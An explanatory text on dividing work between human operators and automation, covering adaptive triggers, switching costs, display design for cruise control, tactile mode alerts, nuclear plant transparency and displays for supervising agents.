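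Suppose drivers meet 900 simple hazards and 100 hard ones. Without automation, they mishandle 0.5% of the simple ones and 5% of the hard ones, or 9.5 in total. Automation reduces the failures on simple hazards to 0.1%, which would bring the total down to 5.9 if drivers kept their skill. But if their skill declines and they mishandle 10% of the hard hazards, the total rises to 10.9. Kaber gives no measurements of how fast drivers' skills decline, so this example shows only that total failures could rise. A carmaker could test for this in a simulator by comparing how experienced users of the automation and other drivers handle hard hazards.

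### Changing the division during work

In the cases discussed so far, the designer fixes the division of work in advance. With adaptive automation, the system changes the division during operation, for example by taking over a task when the operator gets busy. With adaptable automation, the operator changes it.

An operator and an automated system can share control or trade it. They share control when they act on the same task at once, as when a lane-keeping system applies a gentle force to the wheel while the driver steers. They trade control when one hands the task to the other, as when a pilot switches on an autopilot. Sharing keeps the operator involved and avoids sudden takeovers, but the operator may not be able to tell how much of the control input is their own, and the two may work against each other. Trading makes it clearer who is in control, but there is a risk at each handover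 that neither will do the task.

An adaptive system needs a trigger. This can be an event, such as the start of a landing, a sign of the operator's state, such as heart rate, or a drop in the operator's performance. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested two kinds of trigger in 1996. Participants in a flight simulation did a tracking task and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines, and they had to notice when it failed. They completed three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly took it over. The remaining participants left the task automated throughout.

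All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than before, although the engine task was automated again. A brief return to manual control therefore improved monitoring for at least the remaining 40 minutes or so of the experiment. The timetable worked without measuring the operator, so a company could try this cheaply. But the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last over months of work, when operators may come to treat the manual period as routine.

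More recent evidence is favourable but hard to interpret. *Teaming With Technology* (Jessica Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive or adaptable automation with a fixed level of automation or with manual work. Changing the division of work improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60), improved the handling of failures and related safety measures by about 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55), and reduced workload by about 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75). All three intervals have the same width, although not every study measured every outcome, so the figures are probably rounded and give only a rough idea of the size of the effects. In the comparisons with manual work, some of the benefit may have come from having automation at all rather than from changing it.

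Only two of the 35 studies in the meta-analysis tested how well people did the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation. So the meta-analysis can't show whether adaptive automation preserves skill, which is one of the main arguments for it.

Johnson found the largest gains when the operator's state triggered the change, and the smallest and least consistent when performance did. In experiments by Sauer and colleagues that the paper cites, performance triggers sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. A performance trigger worked well in the 1996 experiment, but that trigger gave a task back to people who were neglecting it. Having a task taken away after a mistake may feel like a reprimand, and the operator may have been about to correct the mistake.

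### The cost of switching

Whenever the division of tasks between operator and automation changes, the operator also has to notice and understand the change. Three aids that can each be on or off have eight possible combinations. If the system chooses the combination, the operator faces uncommanded mode changes, like those that have confused airline pilots, when he is already busy. Johnson reports that some studies warn of this problem. An operator who doesn't expect the change may fail to take over because he thinks the automation is still doing the task.

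Whether switching automation on and off reduces workload overall seems to depend on what the automation does. In a 2013 experiment, 60 students operated a simulated ground robot while watching a video feed for threats and a map for changes. One group had a sound that announced changes on the map, and the other had automatic driving. Compared with leaving the aid on all the time, turning it on only in busy periods reduced workload for the group with the sound but increased it for the group with automatic driving. This may be because operators don't have to do anything when the sound is turned off, but have to pick up the joystick and find the route when automatic driving is. Automatic driving also did little to relieve the students' main difficulty, which was watching the screens.

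A badly set trigger can make the system repeatedly take a task and give it back. Suppose the system estimates workload on a scale from 0 to 100, takes over a task when the estimate passes 70 and returns it when the estimate falls below 70. If taking the task reduces workload by 20, an operator at 75 drops to 55, gets the task back and returns to 75. The designer can prevent this by setting a lower threshold for returning the task. With a threshold of 45, the system keeps the task until the operator's workload would be below 65 after taking it back.

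Letting the operator decide when to automate a task avoids unexpected changes, but an overloaded operator may be too busy to ask for help. Johnson describes a compromise in which the system offers to take a task and the operator accepts or refuses. This works if the operator has a few seconds to answer. If not, the designer can tie the changes to events the operator can see coming, such as the start of a landing, so that the operator knows in advance which tasks to do.

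## Showing operators what the automation is doing

An operator who shares work with automation has to know what the automation is doing. Lee and Seppelt write that automation typically gives too little feedback, but warn that excessive or badly presented feedback adds to the operator's workload and can cancel the benefit of automating. If a plant has 200 automatic valves and controllers that each change state once an hour on average, a screen that announces every change will give the operator a message about every 18 seconds, nearly always about equipment that is working normally.

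A designer could show nothing until the automation fails, which is known as display by exception. This keeps the screen uncluttered, but it works only if the automation can detect its own failure. Operators also never see how the automation normally behaves, so when a message appears, they have little to compare the current behavior with.

Some automation can safely stay out of sight. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of "transparent". Operators can see into automation if its goals, activities and inner workings are visible to them, and they see through it if it works so unobtrusively that they seem to be dealing directly with the task. Electronic stability control, which corrects a skid without alerting the driver, is transparent in the second sense. A driver in a skid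 would gain little from watching it work.

Boeing also hid software on the 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensors activated the software on two flights. The pilots struggled against a system that their manual did not mention, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Skraaning and colleagues ask whether the software might have been safe if it had compared several sensors, and they don't conclude that hidden automation is always wrong. But unlike stability control, Boeing's design depended on the pilots to counteract the software when it went wrong. Designers can't hide automation if the operator has to step in after it fails.

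### What each type needs to show

Operators need information that helps them make a decision, and the decision depends on what the automation does.

| Automation | What the operator has to decide | What the display needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| Detects and alerts | Whether to act at once or check first | The reading behind the alert, the threshold, and whether the sensor is working |
| Diagnoses and recommends | Whether to accept the advice | The evidence for and against it, and the costs it assumes |
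| Controls a process | Whether to take over, and when | How close the automation is to its limits |
| Has many modes | Whether the next action will be the expected one | The current mode, the next mode and what will trigger the change |
| Carries out delegated tasks | Whether to let the agent continue | The goal as the agent has interpreted it, its progress and its next steps |

A display can be accurate and still leave out what the operator needs. When a lane-keeping system steers against the pull of a leaking tyre, a picture of the car in the middle of its lane gives the driver no reason to worry. A display of how hard the system is steering would show the problem growing. But more information doesn't guarantee a better decision. In the X-ray experiments, most physicians accepted wrong AI advice even when it came with an explanation.

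### A display of cruise control's limits

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visibile*, designed a display for automation that controls a process. Their simulated cruise control kept 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead but could not brake harder than 0.28 g, so the driver had to brake when the car ahead slowed more sharply. The display combined range rate, which is the driver's speed minus the speed of the car ahead, with the two quantities that Goodrich and Boer used in their cruise control:

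Time headway = distance to the car ahead ÷ driver's speed

Inverse time-to-collision = range rate ÷ distance to the car ahead

Time-to-collision is how long the cars would take to touch if both kept their present speeds. It is infinite when the speeds are equal, which is awkward to draw. Its inverse is zero when the speeds are equal and increases with the danger, so a designer can use it to set the size of a shape.

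Suppose a driver is travelling at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car travelling at 20. The headway is 2 seconds. The inverse time-to-collision is 5 ÷ 50, or 0.1 per second, so the cars would collide in 10 seconds. The car ahead then brakes to 15 metres per second, and the gap shrinks to 40 metres before the driver's car has slowed. The headway is now 1.6 seconds, a fifth less, but the inverse time-to-collision has risen to 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25 per second, so the cars would collide in 4 seconds. A driver who judged by headway alone would underestimate the change.

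The display showed a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. The shape moved down as headway decreased, grew taller as inverse time-to-collision increased, and grew wider as range rate increased. It was a triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver was catching up to the car ahead or matching its speed, and a trapezoid when the car ahead was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the limits of the system's braking, so the driver could see the shape approach those limits.

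Twenty-four people drove in a simulator, some with the display and some without it. In heavy traffic, the car ahead repeatedly braked harder than the cruise control could. Drivers without the display took longer to brake when the failure was larger, while those with it braked sooner and had similar response times whatever the size of the failure. Drivers with the display also braked in response to more of the failures and had no collisions, while the other group had five. The display didn't seem to overload them. While driving in rain, they answered spoken questions about restaurants no less accurately than drivers without it, and took 2.9 seconds on average instead of 4.1.

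The collisions are weaker evidence than the braking times. If the display made no difference and each collision was equally likely in either group, all five would still fall in the same group about 6% of the time. Lee and Seppelt later wrote in a chapter that the display did better than the standard interface, but the comparison group had no display at all. Seppelt and Lee considered no display a fair substitute for the standard interface because many production cars displayed only fixed settings. The experiment therefore supports giving drivers this information, but a simple light that came on at the braking limit might have helped as much as the moving shape.

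Drivers could also meet up to 44 failures in a 20-minute drive, which gave them good reason to keep looking at the screen. In a car whose cruise control rarely reaches its limits, they might stop looking. Seppelt and Lee instead expect the display to help more when failures are rare, because drivers without it would become complacent. Only a longer trial could show which effect is larger.

In rain, where failures occurred because the radar stopped detecting the car ahead, the display did not measurably improve braking. One reason is that drivers mostly switched the cruise control off, which left only 46 braking responses to analyse. The display was also less clear. It froze while the radar was blocked and then jumped to the new position, but its colour faded as the rain got heavier, which made the freezing hard to notice.

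A display that uses the same sensor as the automation can't show an obstacle that the sensor has missed, just as the *Royal Majesty*'s map couldn't show the error in its own position data. A designer has to show the sensor's condition separately, or give the operator an independent source to compare with the display.

### Rules for visual displays

Lee and Seppelt use the term "representation aiding" for graphics that let people see a relationship they would otherwise have to work out. They list three rules that Guerlain and colleagues proposed for showing how complex process control works.

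The first rule is to create emergent features that match important relationships in the process. An emergent feature is a pattern that depends on how several pieces of data combine, such as two lines becoming parallel. For example, whether water boils depends on its temperature and pressure. At 150°C and 10 times atmospheric pressure, water is about 30 degrees below its boiling point. If the pressure falls to 4 times atmospheric, the water will boil even though its temperature hasn't risen. An operator reading separate temperature and pressure dials has to remember this relationship. A display could instead draw one bar for the temperature and another for the boiling point at the current pressure, so the operator would see the gap between them close as the pressure fell.

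The area of the cruise control triangle similarly shows how much braking is needed. If the car ahead keeps a steady speed, the constant braking needed to avoid hitting it is half of range rate times inverse time-to-collision. These quantities set the triangle's width and height, so if the display scales both evenly, the triangle's area is proportional to the braking needed. In the example above, that braking rises from 0.25 to 1.25 metres per second squared, so the driver sees the triangle grow to five times its area and doesn't have to calculate anything.

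The second rule is to use visual features that suit the data. A designer should show an amount by position or size, because colour and texture don't make it clear which way is "more". The cruise control display followed this rule for speed and distance but not for rain, which it showed by fading from yellow to grey.

The third rule is to show each value in a meaningful context, such as its target or permitted range. An operator learns little from "Valve 80% open" alone. If the display also shows that the controller usually keeps the valve 40% open, the operator can see that the controller is compensating for something and that the valve can open only a little further. Dekker and Woods similarly recommend displays that highlight changes and include enough history for operators to predict what will happen next.

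A clear display can also make people trust automation more than they should. Lee and Seppelt report that trust tends to increase when information is concrete, consistent and well organised, and that people found a research article more trustworthy when it included a formal photograph of its author. A designer who improves a display therefore has to check that operators still notice when the underlying data are bad.

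### Signalling mode changes by touch

Pilots can miss a mode change because it appears as a few letters on one of many displays. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes an experiment by Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter that used touch to signal changes in the automation. They divided 21 flight instructors into three equal groups to fly a simulator. One group received only visual signals of the changes, another felt a vibration on the wrist, and the third received both.

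Pilots with only visual signals noticed 83% of the changes. A pilot with an 83% chance of noticing each change would notice all of six changes only about a third of the time. Pilots with vibration noticed 100% of the changes according to Lee and Seppelt, and nearly all of them according to Ohio State University. The vibration also cut their response time from five seconds to about two for one kind of event, and by about a second for most others. According to Lee and Seppelt, it didn't interfere with visual tasks the pilots were doing at the same time.

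Touch has limits too. Pilots sometimes missed a vibration on an arm they were using, and the aircraft's own vibration could mask it. A single buzz also shows only that something has changed, so the pilot still has to read a display to find out what. A buzz might have led the Asiana pilots to notice that the autothrottle had gone into HOLD, but they would still have needed to know that HOLD doesn't control airspeed. The device would probably work best if it vibrated only for changes the automation makes by itself, because pilots might learn to ignore it if it also vibrated for every change they commanded.

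In a later simulator study, Sarter and Mark Nikolic tested visual signals at the edge of the pilot's field of view. The signals were probably less effective than vibration but much more effective than ordinary indicators. They could be useful in a cockpit where vibration is hard to feel.

### Transparency in nuclear control rooms

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in full nuclear plant simulators to test displays that show operators what the automation is doing. In the first two, the displays covered the automation of individual components. This automation included interlocks, which block actions that would be unsafe in the current conditions, and controllers. The displays appeared to improve the crews' performance. In the third experiment, automation carried out the steps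 of operating procedures and dedicated displays presented it as an agent, but no such improvement appeared.

The third experiment changed both the type of automation and the display format, so the results don't establish that transparency works for components but not for agents. The crews may have benefited less because procedure automation is harder to follow or because they had to consult a dedicated display. The difference could also be due to chance, because experiments with licensed crews are usually small.

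An experiment that varied both factors could separate these explanations. Some crews would use component automation and others procedure automation, and information about each type would appear either beside the plant readings or on a dedicated display. If the type of automation matters, procedure automation should show little benefit with either format. If the format matters instead, both types should show little benefit with a dedicated display.

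Until somebody does this, the results give designers a reason to show operators what component automation is doing. They also show that a designer can't assume a principle that worked for valves and controllers will work for an agent, though they don't prove that each type of automation needs its own kind of display. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 simulator experiment as evidence that too much information about the automation can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

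### Displays for supervising agents

Much of the research on showing operators what agents are doing uses the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. Its first level shows the agent's goals and actions, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds the outcomes it predicts. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues found the evidence for this model unconvincing. More transparency sometimes improved performance and trust, but the effects on situation awareness were weak or absent. Researchers had also put different information at the same level, which makes the experiments hard to compare. Each level also adds to the one before, so an experiment that only moves up the levels can't easily separate the effect of the kind of information from the effect of the amount.

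*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis on automatic collision avoidance at sea, includes a systematic review that Van de Merwe and colleagues published in 2022. Across 17 articles, they found that transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding to workload, but the results varied with the task, the agent and the display. In an experiment, also in the thesis, 34 navigators interpreted the decisions of a collision avoidance system. More transparency improved their awareness without adding to their workload, but they took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. A ship's officer may have time for this when the other ship is far away, but a driver about to hit something doesn't.

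Other experiments have had less favourable results. In a fishing task, Bond found that greater transparency did not improve performance or situation awareness, and participants became overwhelmed. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, note that showing operators more information usually helps them use advice accurately, but can also bias them towards agreeing with it. An operator may take a detailed explanation as a sign that the advice is right.

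An AI coding agent's complete log is usually too long to read, so the user needs a summary. But if the agent misunderstands the task and writes the summary, the summary can repeat the misunderstanding. A list of changed files produced by separate software is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. The agent's statement of its goal is still useful, since the user can compare it with what they asked for.

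Touch may also help people who supervise autonomous vehicles. Wang and colleagues tested this with a simulated ground vehicle and drone, comparing camera views on screens, a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each hazard, and both together. When monitoring the drone, participants rated their situation awareness at 16.0 on average with the screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, with or without the screens. The differences were smaller for the ground vehicle. The vest had no measurable effect on workload. It used simple pulses because sweeping vibrations had confused people in pilot tests when several hazards approached at once.

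These are participants' ratings of their own awareness, so they don't show that the vest helped anyone detect more hazards. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which scores on this questionnaire were related more closely to people's confidence than to what they knew. Participants also reported the number, positions and order of the hazards after each trial, and the accuracy of those reports would be better evidence. The simulation supplied the hazards' directions to the vest. In a real vehicle, sensors would have to detect the hazards first, and the operator would feel nothing when the sensors missed one.
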